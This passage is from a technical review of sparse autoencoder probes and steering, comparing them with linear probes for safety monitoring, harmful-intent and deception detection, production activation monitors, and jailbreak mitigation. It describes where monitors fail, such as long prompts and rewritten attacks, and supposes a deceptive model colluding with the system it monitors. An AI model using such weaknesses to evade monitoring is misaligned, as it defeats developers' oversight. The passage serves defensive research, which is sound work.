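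The most informative failure came from a test of covariate shift, in which the researchers trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" in English and tested them on French translations. One latent from the 131,000-latent SAE detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, but it did not respond to the French phrase at all, and its AUC in French was 0.64.

They first suspected that the SAE probes were relying on irrelevant latents, so they had a language model rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed the lowest-ranked. This raised AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but failed on a third. The gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift, so the main problem was that the relevant latents did not carry over to the new texts.

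*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar gap for images. On ordinary photographs, a linear classifier reached an F1 score of 0.998, while the best combinations of latents from two types of SAE reached 0.897 and 0.752. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. This is weaker evidence, because the two methods did not receive equivalent supervision and the linear classifier was scored on its own training data.

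Researchers now also use the 113 tasks to compare dictionaries. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, tests probes limited to one or five latents. This measures how cleanly a dictionary isolates a concept, and a dictionary could score higher on this test while its probes still perform worse than an ordinary linear probe.

### Reading the whole prompt

A probe that uses only the last token may miss evidence from earlier in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried *max-pooling*, which takes each latent's highest activation on any token. A latent for anthrax that activates once, halfway through a long prompt, still counts. With max-pooling, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

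The baselines were still using only the last token. To give them the same opportunity, the researchers trained an *attention-pooled* linear probe:

score = Σ a_t (v·h_t), where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ exp(q·h_s)

Here h_t is the activation at token t, and both sums run over all the tokens in the prompt. The vector v acts as an ordinary probe's weights and q determines how much each token counts; both are learned during training. When this probe was included and the last-token or pooled version of each method was chosen by validation score, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

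These rates rest on few datasets. The paper describes a sample of 60, but its table of results lists 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. Four rows from that table show how results varied:

| Task | Linear probe, last token | Best of six SAE probes | Attention-pooled linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
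| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.903 |

The SAE column shows the highest of six test scores, which favors SAEs. On hate speech, a researcher who compared only the first two columns would attribute a gain of 0.066 to the latents, but a linear probe that uses the whole prompt gains 0.090.

The comparison was also unequal because the SAE probes combined tokens using fixed rules (max-pooling and averaging), while the linear probe learned how much weight to give each token. Learned weights might have helped the SAE probes too.

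### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

The pooling experiment was a response to an earlier positive result. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts, using SAEs for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3 Sonnet. With max-pooling, SAE probes matched or slightly beat raw-activation probes on the synthetic test sets. Raw-activation probes did slightly better on a test set labelled "human".

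Kantamneni and colleagues offer two explanations for why Anthropic's result differs from theirs. Anthropic tested a single task, which could be one of the few where SAE probes win. Its baseline was also weak, because it applied max-pooling to each entry of the activation separately. A latent's maximum measures how strongly something appeared anywhere in the prompt, but a single entry of the residual stream has no such clear meaning. Taking the maximum of each entry therefore combines values from different tokens into a vector that describes none of those tokens.

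Anthropic's result on translated text is harder to dismiss. On a test set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into base64 (a way of encoding data as letters and digits), the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90. This is the reverse of the "living room" result. The experiments differ in model, pooling and task, so the cause is uncertain, but the SAE's training data is a good candidate. Anthropic trained its SAE on a mix that was 90% biology data, and adding such data improved the SAE probes on every test set except the "human" one. Subhash and Josh attributed their failures on translated text to Gemma Scope's mostly English training data.

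Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-relevant datasets when the probes pooled over tokens, used every latent and reduced each latent to on or off, but their neural baseline used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added the on-or-off step to their pooled probes, performance fell. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that the positive and negative findings need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in their representations, classifiers, baselines and pooling.

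Latents may also be worth using when they are slightly less accurate. Bricken and colleagues built a small decision tree that checked whether a prompt mentioned dangerous pathogens, how to aerosolise something, or how to keep a pathogen viable. Their decision trees were less accurate than logistic regression, but a reviewer could see why a tree had flagged a prompt. Trees built on latents outperformed trees built on raw activations.

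### Could a perfect SAE lose this test?

In the discussion under Subhash and Josh's post, one reader objected that even an ideal SAE might do badly in this evaluation. Imagine an SAE with no reconstruction error and one latent for every feature the model represents. The reader gave three reasons why its probes could still lose:

- The model may represent the relevant concept at some other layer than the one tested.
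- The model may not represent it linearly at any layer. Whether one half of a prompt follows from the other could be such a case.
- The concept may be a combination of many features, more than k latents can cover.

In all three cases, a baseline can combine many weakly related signals to make a decent prediction, while an SAE probe can use only a few latents.

A little algebra shows where the ideal SAE would lose ground. With no error, h = Σ z_i d_i + b_dec, where d_i is the direction of latent i. For any linear probe with weights w and constant b:

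w·h + b = Σ z_i (w·d_i) + w·b_dec + b

The right-hand side is an SAE probe that gives latent i the weight w·d_i. An ideal SAE can therefore reproduce every linear probe if the SAE probe can use all the latents. But if w overlaps with a thousand active latents, limiting k to 128 discards most of them, and the ideal SAE would lose for that reason. Removing the limit would bring back the problem of fitting many weights from few examples.

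Some of the evidence fits this objection. On almost every task, AUC rose as Kantamneni and colleagues increased k towards 512, usually without a sharp jump, as one would expect if many tasks draw on many latents. The evidence gives less support to the suggestion that the baselines benefited from non-linear methods. Logistic regression was most often the best baseline, so a single direction in activation space usually captured as much usable signal as the more flexible methods did.

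The objection doesn't explain the "living room" failure. Recognising a phrase is a simple task, and a single latent was enough to do it in English. Linear probes trained on English examples did much better than SAE probes on the translated tasks, so layer 20 contained a linear signal that worked across languages and that the SAE probe missed.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removed all three of the reader's reasons by design. It used artificial 768-dimensional activations generated from 16,384 known features, each lying along a single direction. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, too few to cover every feature, but the benchmark scored each latent only on the feature it matched best. The SAEs still classified poorly, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard as reproducing the result on real models. Real language models are unlikely to be easier, since their features may not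 be linear.

One participant in the online discussion agreed that the probing results matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovering unknown features. They also agreed that testing a single layer was somewhat unfair to SAEs, but doubted that more layers would change much. Their main point was that an SAE might faithfully capture the model's own concepts but miss the ones people want to detect, which would make it much less useful in practice.

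The reply is persuasive for monitoring, because a developer who wants to catch a known harm needs the better detector, regardless of why the other falls short. But the objection holds for auditing, because a test that supplies labelled examples of the target can't measure how well a method finds targets nobody has thought of. Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even a dictionary of the model's true features might improve probes only slightly.

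### Is reconstruction error to blame?

Bricken and colleagues tested most directly whether an SAE's reconstruction error contains information that a probe could use. They trained a classifier on the error alone and gave its prediction to the SAE probe as an extra input. This closed the gap where the SAE probe had trailed the raw-activation probe, so the error did contain usable information.

But a classifier that used only the error did about as well as one that used the latents or the raw activations. The team did not investigate why, but suggested shrinkage as a cause, which would leave a faint copy of each active latent in the error. A classifier can use those copies even if the SAE has missed no concept. The experiment shows that the error contains useful information, but not how much of it is missing from the latents.

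Comparisons between SAEs are also mixed. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAEs with more active latents per token made better probes, but wider dictionaries made almost no difference, even though both changes normally reduce reconstruction error. Newer SAE designs with lower error brought no statistically significant gain. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studies spam detection with as few as one to ten positive examples and 1,750 negative ones, much like the data a monitor for rare misbehaviour would have. An SAE with 262,000 latents and about 259 active per token did worse than one with 16,000 latents and 408 active.

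Of the 2026 work, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reversing the finding that SAE probes don't beat linear probes, and it attributes their weak results to the SAE's dictionary. It argues that superposition should give sparse methods an advantage, because interference can stop a linear probe from reading a concept that a sparse method could recover. For a million concepts with 100 active at once, it estimates that sparse recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. These estimates are rough because they come from scaling formulas without their constants, but Gemma-2-9B's 3,500 dimensions fall well between them.

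They tested the idea on artificial data in which familiar concepts appeared in new combinations. When given the true dictionary, a search run separately on each activation to find the best sparse combination recovered the concepts almost perfectly. Linear probes and SAEs both failed on the new combinations. Using the slower search with the SAE's own dictionary did not close the gap, because many of the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong.

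Results on real models were encouraging but limited. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, the slower search with a learned dictionary was the only unsupervised method to beat probes on raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets, a weaker result than beating linear probes. On the artificial data, the classical dictionary-learning method also failed as the number of concepts grew, so nobody yet knows how to get a good enough dictionary for a large model.

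A more accurate reconstruction might not fix the problem. Suppose a perfect SAE has separate latents for "living room" in English and in French, whose unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.6. A linear probe along the English direction gives the French phrase a score of 0.6. An SAE probe trained on English examples selects the English latent, which does not activate on French text, so it gives the phrase a score of 0. The SAE probe fails to generalise because the SAE splits the concept into two latents, even though no information is lost.

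## Does the reconstruction lose what a safety monitor needs?

An SAE's reconstruction keeps almost everything a monitor needs on prompts that resemble its training examples, but loses noticeably more on unfamiliar ones. Google DeepMind found this by training the same kind of linear probe on raw activations and on an SAE's reconstructions of them. A probe trained on SAE latents can fail because it uses too few of them, because they divide a concept awkwardly, or because the SAE has dropped the relevant signal. The DeepMind comparison comes close to testing only the last of these causes.

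### Detecting harmful intent

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect prompts that ask for help with something harmful. The label depends on the user's intent, so a harmful request still counts if a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) succeeds and the model complies. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage because a probe that uses only a few latents should learn fewer accidental patterns and so work better on new kinds of prompt.

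They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the model in the 113-dataset study. They had 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. The training and validation prompts came from one public collection of harmful requests and one of ordinary instructions. The OOD prompts came from other collections, including one of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

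The team also reframed many prompts, adding jailbreaks to some harmful requests and turning some alarming text into harmless requests by asking the model only to do something like count the words. The OOD set used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the probes had not seen in training, so a monitor that only recognised alarming words or familiar jailbreaks would do badly on it.

Linear probes on raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set. Probes that used a single latent did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes with five latents closed most of the gap, and those with about 20 fit the training data and did well on the validation set. But these sparse probes still did distinctly worse than linear probes on the OOD set, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

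One possible reason the SAEs did worse than linear probes was their training data. Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Fine-tuning them on real chat exchanges closed about half of the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well, and adding the experiment's own prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference. A lack of relevant training text therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

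The SAEs did help in another way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the linear probes might have learned the same accidental patterns and generalised less well. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets without an SAE, so Smith and colleagues thought a simpler method would probably have worked here too.

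The question marks also show why a near-perfect score needs checking. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 might not be identifying malicious content, since a probe can score well by using a shortcut in the data. The OOD set makes it less likely that the probe relies on a shortcut here, but it covers only a handful of jailbreaks.

### A probe trained on the reconstruction

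To test whether the SAE discarded useful information, the team trained linear probes on the reconstruction ĥ instead of the raw activation h. The table shows how much the probes' performance fell.

| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on test data from the same distribution | Loss on OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

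Smith and colleagues don't name the metric for these figures. If it is AUC, as in their other probe results, the original SAE's reconstruction lowers the out-of-distribution score from about 0.999 to about 0.951. The raw probe would then rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 in 1,000 pairs, and the reconstruction probe in about 1 in 20.

This test removes the handicaps of a sparse probe. A reconstruction has as many entries as the original activation, so both probes have the same number of weights, and they learn from the same labelled prompts. The reconstruction probe can also draw on every active latent. For any given weights w and constant b, the scores differ only through the reconstruction error:

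w·ĥ + b = (w·h + b) − w·e

Only error along w changes the score, as in the example in the first section. If the useful signal is in the error, the probe must rely on other signals in the reconstruction.

Even so, a worse score does not prove that the information is gone. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) cautions that, with continuous inputs such as activations, a probe's failure needs separate analysis before it can be attributed to information loss. The reconstruction might still contain a signal that works on the OOD prompts, but a probe trained on familiar prompts might no longer learn to use it. One could check by training a new probe on reconstructions of some OOD prompts and testing it on the rest. A near-perfect score would mean that the signal had survived. But a monitor that has to work on attacks nobody has labelled yet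 would perform worse whether or not the signal survived.

### Why the loss appears on unfamiliar prompts

A probe trained on SAE reconstructions can match one trained on the original activations on familiar data but do much worse elsewhere. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first reflecting harmful intent and the second alarming wording. In the training data the two always occur together, so harmful prompts produce (2, 1) and harmless ones produce (0, 0). A linear probe trained on these activations could learn the weights (2, 1). If the SAE has no latent for intent, it reconstructs harmful prompts as (0, 1) and harmless ones as (0, 0), and a probe trained on these reconstructions learns the weights (0, 1). Both probes separate the training data perfectly.

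The probes differ on prompts where intent and wording come apart:

| Prompt | Activation | Score from raw activation | Score from reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in mild language | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless task involving alarming text | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The raw probe ranks the harmful request higher and the reconstruction probe ranks it lower. The real SAEs did far better. Their reconstructions lost only about 0.05, so they must have kept most of the useful signal.

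The SAE's training does little to preserve the rest, because it averages the error over text that is mostly ordinary. If a direction matters on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 20% of the variance there, dropping it raises the overall fraction of variance unexplained by only about 0.002 percentage points. A developer looking at that average would not notice that the direction was missing. A test on familiar prompts might not reveal it either. In the DeepMind experiment, the original SAE's out-of-distribution loss was about 27 times its loss on ordinary test data.

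How much a drop of 0.048 matters depends on which prompts the monitor misranks, because a monitor that checks every request must raise very few false alarms. Suppose its AUC is 0.95 because 5% of attacks score below every harmless prompt. It can still catch the other 95% with no false alarms. But the AUC is also 0.95 if 5% of harmless prompts score above every attack, and a monitor limited to a 1% false-alarm rate would then catch nothing. The DeepMind figures don't distinguish between these cases, so the practical effect of the lost signal could be modest or severe.

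### Would better reconstruction fix the problem?

Smith and colleagues give four possible reasons why the sparse probes generalise poorly, and suspect that several apply at once. Only one of the four is directly about reconstruction error.

| Possible cause | Would it also hurt a probe on the reconstruction? | Would lower error fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts | No | No |
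| The latents do not capture the relevant concepts cleanly | Not by itself | Not necessarily |
| The dictionary lacks some of the relevant directions | Yes | Yes, if the improvement covers those directions |
| The latents capture accidental patterns as well as they capture the real signal | Not by itself | No |

Harmful intent may be too complicated for a few latents to capture, even in a perfect SAE. The concept may also be vague, since the labels depend on the values of the people who wrote the rules. The team point out that if the labels were vague, it would be surprising that linear probes generalised so well. One reader of their post objected that the model's concept may differ from the benchmark's, as a reader of the 113-dataset study had. The reader of the team's post proposed testing whether latents predict the model's behaviour, such as a later refusal. That would be a better test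 of how well an SAE describes the model, but it would not measure how well the latents detect harmful requests.

If the latents are unclean, a concept may be spread over several of them or mixed with other concepts. A linear probe on the full reconstruction can often recombine the pieces, but a probe limited to a few latents may not be able to. Lower reconstruction error does not guarantee cleaner latents, as the English and French "living room" example in the previous section shows.

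Fine-tuning on chat data closed about half of the gap for SAE probes but reduced the reconstruction probe's OOD loss by only about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039. This suggests that fine-tuning made the concept easier to find among the latents without restoring much of the missing signal, so unclean latents may be a large part of the problem. The inference is tentative because the two figures come from different comparisons and the team considered their setup noisy.

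The best explanation for the loss on the reconstruction itself is that directions are missing, so a more accurate SAE should help with this loss. But an SAE can lower its average error without restoring the particular directions a monitor needs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. A lower FVU would therefore not be enough to show that a new SAE had fixed the DeepMind problem, and one would have to repeat the OOD test with it.

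A probe can learn accidental patterns however accurate the reconstruction is. A more complete dictionary may contain latents for both the real signal and the formatting quirks that happen to accompany it, and the training labels alone are not enough to separate the two. A person could read the latents and remove the suspicious ones. The team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, which helped both kinds of probe.

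### Deception and content moderation

Monitoring for deception is a harder version of the same problem, because developers have few confirmed examples of a model strategically deceiving its users. A probe has to learn from artificial examples and then detect real deception. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this task in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Smith and colleagues report that linear probes did better than SAE probes in that study. The result extends the pattern to a second safety target, but it does not show that reconstruction error was responsible, since any of the four causes above could produce it.

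Tillman and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, obtained better results for SAEs in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents, 64 of them active per token, to detect harassment, violence, false answers and film-review sentiment. When the test data resembled the training data, SAE probes that took each latent's maximum over the whole text generally beat linear probes on the last token. They did not test attention-pooled linear probes, which had removed most of the SAE probes' advantage in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests.

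They then tested harassment and violence detection under two kinds of shift, from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. At the same level of performance on familiar data, the SAE probes generalised worse than the last-token probes in two of the four cases, both involving the change of language.

Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on the *pre-activations*, the encoder's values for all the latents before the SAE sets all but about 64 per token to zero. Because there are far more latents than entries in h, these values generally contain enough information to recover h exactly. If setting most of them to zero destroyed something the monitor needed, probes on the pre-activations should do better than probes on the latents that remain. Tillman and Mossing found no substantial difference once they took the maximum over tokens. However, they appear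 to have made this comparison on familiar data, where the DeepMind reconstructions also lost almost nothing. Their probes also used only about 1,000 of the pre-activations, which limits how much of the extra information the probes could use.

The method that generalised best was a *prompted probe*, which does not use an SAE. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the model's activation just before it would answer. This probe matched or beat the ordinary last-token probe in all four OOD cases. It takes more compute because the model has to process the text again with the question attached. It might also fail badly if a deceptive model recognised the question and cooperated with the system it was meant to monitor.

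### Monitors in use in 2026

Google and Anthropic have both described monitors that read raw activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) presents probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

Their experiments show that avoiding reconstruction error does not make a monitor reliable. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks, but 99% of attacks in prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless code. Suppose 500 harmful tokens score +10 and the other 899,500 score −1. The average is about −0.99, almost the same as the −1 an entirely harmless prompt would get, even though every harmful token has a high score.

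Kramár and colleagues solved most of this problem by changing how the probe combines tokens. The probe they selected computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. This reduced the miss rate on long prompts to 3%, even though the probe was trained only on short ones. Taking the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many scores that could be too high. One variant caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe flagged only about 1% of them, but it still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose.

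Developers don't rely on a probe alone because of false alarms. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and caught 91% of short attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would produce about 91 correct alarms and 7,000 false ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a system that sends only the probe's uncertain cases to a language model. With about 8% of cases sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

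Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has a similar structure. A linear probe is applied to Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it writes, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suspicious exchanges go to a separate language model, and the final score combines both outputs. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe referred about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In roughly 1,700 hours of trying to defeat the system, testers found one serious weakness but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

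In tests on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, the probe did consistently worse when it read fewer layers. An SAE on a single layer would therefore leave out useful information even if it reconstructed that layer perfectly. SAEs on every layer might recover that information, but the developer would have to train all of them, and their reconstruction errors could still hide signals that the raw activations contain.

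Anthropic appears to have kept this approach for newer models. In July 2026, the security company NeuralTrust described a probe that screens the activations of all Claude Opus 5 traffic for prohibited cybersecurity requests. Flagged conversations go to a language model. NeuralTrust did not say whether the probe uses raw activations or SAE latents.

An SAE might also have worked in these products, but a linear probe is simpler, and a developer with plenty of labelled attacks has little reason to train an SAE first. At least one company has chosen SAE probes. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a monitor that finds personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese company. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message, and a classifier labels every token using SAE latents from that model.

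The developers trained the monitor on synthetic messages to protect customers' privacy, so it had to generalise to real ones. The SAE probe found more of the personal information in real messages than probes on raw activations did, including attention-pooled probes. This is a counterexample to the idea that SAE probes always generalise worse. However, the account is Goodfire's own, about a product built with its technology, and a smaller model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probe on one measure and beat it on another.

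The monitor uses only the SAE's encoder and never computes a reconstruction, so reconstruction error affects it only by changing which latents the SAE learned. Goodfire suggests that a small dictionary may have helped the monitor generalise. The SAE has 32,768 latents, or eight per entry in the activation, while most earlier work used about 32 per entry. With fewer latents, the SAE may be less likely to split one concept across several, which would help a probe trained on limited data. Smaller dictionaries usually reconstruct less accurately, so if Goodfire is right, a choice that probably increased reconstruction error also helped the monitor generalise.

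## Does reconstruction error matter when steering a model?

Reconstruction error does not affect steering when a developer uses an SAE only to choose a vector and then adds that vector to the model's original activation. It does matter when the developer wants to remove a concept, because the result depends on how accurately the SAE measures the concept and how much of it the latents capture. In published experiments, though, the choice of latents seems to have mattered more than the size of the error.

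### How the error cancels

To steer through an SAE, a developer encodes the activation h, changes some of the latent strengths z, and decodes the result. Let Δ hold a planned change for every latent, let m be a list of ones and zeros that selects the latents to change, and let α set the strength of the edit. The edited latents are z + α(m ⊙ Δ), where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Decoding them gives:

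W_dec(z + α(m ⊙ Δ)) + b_dec = ĥ + αW_dec(m ⊙ Δ) = h − e + αW_dec(m ⊙ Δ)

If this vector replaces h, the model undergoes the intended change but also loses the whole error e. Even with α at zero, it would run on the bare reconstruction and suffer the full loss gap. But anyone who has h can calculate e, and adding it back gives:

h′ = h + αW_dec(m ⊙ Δ)

The error has cancelled. All that remains of the SAE is a weighted sum of decoder directions.

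For example, the four-latent SAE from the first section reconstructs (3, 2, 1) as (2.5, 0.9, 1.2), leaving an error of (0.5, 1.1, −0.2). Increasing latent 2's activation by 2 should add 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 1.2, 1.6).

| Method | Edited activation | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Replace h with the edited reconstruction | (2.5, 2.1, 2.8) | (−0.5, 0.1, 1.8) |
| Add the error back | (3, 3.2, 2.6) | (0, 1.2, 1.6) |

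In the first row, the unwanted part of the change has a length of 1.22, compared with 2 for the intended part. If the model's writing deteriorated, a researcher might blame the latent for damage that the reconstruction caused.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, derived the same cancellation and checked it on four models. Adding a precomputed vector gave the same activations as running the SAE and adding back its reconstruction error, to within about two parts in ten million on average. The SAE method took 13 to 29 times as long per token. A developer can therefore use an SAE to design the edit and then deploy the model without the SAE.

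The cancellation does not guarantee a good vector. The usual alternative is *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), which needs no SAE. It takes the average activation on examples of wanted behaviour, subtracts the average on examples of unwanted behaviour, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model runs. Since h = W_dec z + b_dec + e, averaging over the same tokens gives:

CAA vector = W_dec Δ + average difference in e

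where Δ is now the average difference in the latents. The CAA vector thus contains everything an SAE vector would contain with all the latents selected, plus whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Steering with a few selected latents discards the rest. That helps if the discarded part is mostly irrelevant to the behaviour and hurts if it carries some of the signal, and the algebra cannot settle which is true for a given task.

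### Removing a concept

*Clamping* sets a latent to a fixed value c whatever its current strength, and *ablating* it means clamping it to zero. With the error added back, the edit is:

h′ = h + (c − z_i)d_i

where d_i is the latent's direction. Unlike a fixed addition, this edit depends on z_i, the strength the SAE measures on each token.

In the example, latent 1 has a measured strength of 2.5, although the activation's component along its direction is 3. Ablating the latent changes (3, 2, 1) to (0.5, 2, 1), leaving a sixth of the component. The remaining 0.5 was part of the reconstruction error, which was added back after the ablation. Leaving the error out would give (0, 0.9, 1.2), which removes the remaining 0.5 but distorts the other two entries. The underestimate matters less when clamping the latent to a high value. Setting it to 20 adds 17.5 when the right amount is 17, a mistake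 of only 3%.

Ablating a latent has no effect on text where the concept is present but the latent doesn't activate. For example, ablating the English "living room" latent from Kantamneni and colleagues' study would not change the model's representation of the French phrase. The reconstruction error can also contain a usable signal, as in Bricken and colleagues' bioweapons test. If the model can use that signal too, ablating every relevant latent may not stop it from using the concept.

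Unlearning, which tries to make a model lose dangerous knowledge, is the clearest safety use of removal. Farrell and colleagues (2024) tried it with SAEs on small Gemma models, using questions about weapons-related biology. Setting the relevant latents to zero was ineffective. Setting them to negative values removed some of the knowledge, but editing many latents at once caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

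Zeroing may leave part of the concept behind, which would explain why negative values are needed. In the example, clamping latent 1 to −0.5 would remove the component exactly. However, negative values could also be needed because other latents, or later layers, carry the knowledge too. A more accurate SAE would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the others.

### Choosing the latents

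The best-known negative result on SAE steering comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model's responses express a given concept. Prompting worked best, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs were not competitive.

Adding a latent's direction to an activation leaves the rest of the activation intact, so a poor result is more likely to come from an unsuitable direction than from reconstruction error. Assogba and colleagues argue that such steering tests use too few latents and rely too much on automatically generated descriptions to pick them. These descriptions reflect the text that activates a latent, which may not predict how the latent affects the model's output. For example, a latent might respond reliably to text about cooking without making the model more likely to write about cooking.

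Arad and colleagues (2025) found that the latents that activate clearly on a concept often differ from those that make the model produce it. When they chose latents by their effect on the output, SAE steering became competitive with supervised methods. This result addresses much of the criticism in AxBench, but it also weakens one argument for SAEs. If a latent's label doesn't reliably predict its effect, a developer has to test latents one by one or use labelled examples, as other steering methods do.

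Using labelled examples to choose latents seems to work reasonably well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares CAA with four existing SAE methods on two models and three tasks. The four methods choose latents by comparing their activity on examples of wanted and unwanted outputs. The figures below are success rates in percent, and the SAE columns give the range over the four methods.

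| Task | Llama-2-7B, CAA | Llama-2-7B, SAE | Gemma-2-2B, CAA | Gemma-2-2B, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge conflicts | 63.6 | 68.5–70.0 | 60.3 | 58.5–59.8 |
| Sentiment | 45.0 | 45.1–65.6 | 42.5 | 44.4–50.0 |
| Detoxification | 67.9 | 72.3–80.8 | 70.8 | 71.3–73.8 |

All four SAE methods beat CAA in five of the six comparisons, though some margins are tiny and some of the gains came with less fluent text. On Llama-2-7B, the method that raised detoxification to 80.8% scored 3.98 for fluency on the sentiment task, compared with 4.37 for CAA. The results show that SAE steering can beat a simple vector when both methods learn from the same kind of examples, but they do not overturn AxBench's findings, because AxBench used different tasks.

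Choosing the highest-ranked latents, as is usual, does not always give the best steering. Liu and colleagues built 32 sets of latents, each combining the 50 highest-ranked with 50 drawn at random from the next 100, and some of these sets steered better than the top 100. When they increased the number of latents from 100 to 1,500, success rates usually levelled off or fell.

Their explanation is that when an SAE splits a concept, one fragment may be very active in the examples and rank highly, while another ranks low even though it would steer the model just as well. Their method, NIFS, starts from the highest-ranked latents and adds others that point in similar directions, weighted by their similarity. The typical gain was about one percentage point, and the largest was 4.5. The SAE stayed the same and only the selection of latents changed, so these gains did not require a more accurate reconstruction.

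*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) goes further by choosing latents for their combined effect. The method records how often each latent is active on examples of the target behaviour, then uses the SAE's weights to estimate how a proposed steering vector would change those frequencies. It adds latents one at a time, choosing whichever should bring the frequencies closest to the target. A separate limit rules out latents that would push the model too far from ordinary text.

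Morise tested whether an SAE steering method could make a model ask a particular kind of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives, without naming the kind in the prompt. On Gemma-2-9B, the method beat an explicit prompt on five of the seven kinds, so prompting, which won in AxBench, does not always win. Morise compared the method with another SAE method but not with CAA, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an SAE was necessary.

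### SAE steering as a defence against jailbreaks

Assogba and colleagues at Apple and ETH Zurich ran the most direct test of SAE steering for safety. Their method, CC-Delta, is designed to reverse the change a jailbreak makes to the model's representation of a harmful request.

It learns from pairs of prompts. One is a plain harmful request, and the other contains the same request inside a jailbreak, for instance an instruction to play an amoral character. For each pair, the method proceeds as follows:

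1. Find the tokens of the harmful request in both prompts and ignore all the others.
2. Average each latent's activation over those tokens and subtract the jailbreak average from the plain one.
3. Discard latents whose averages differ in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect the format of the jailbreaks.
4. Keep latents that shift consistently in one direction, using a statistical test that corrects for the tens of thousands of latents tested.
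5. Rank the survivors by their median shift relative to its variability, and steer with the top n.

When the model is in use, the defence multiplies the average shift for those n latents by α and adds the result to the model's activations at one middle layer. It also adds the reconstruction error back in, so the edit is equivalent to adding a fixed vector.

The researchers combined 808 harmful requests with 12 jailbreaks and set aside half the requests for testing. They trained on only five jailbreaks, all of which wrap the request in a template. Six of the seven unseen jailbreaks rewrite the request, for example by adding an appeal to authority. A thirteenth attack, PAIR, uses another language model to revise a prompt for up to 20 rounds in response to the target model's replies.

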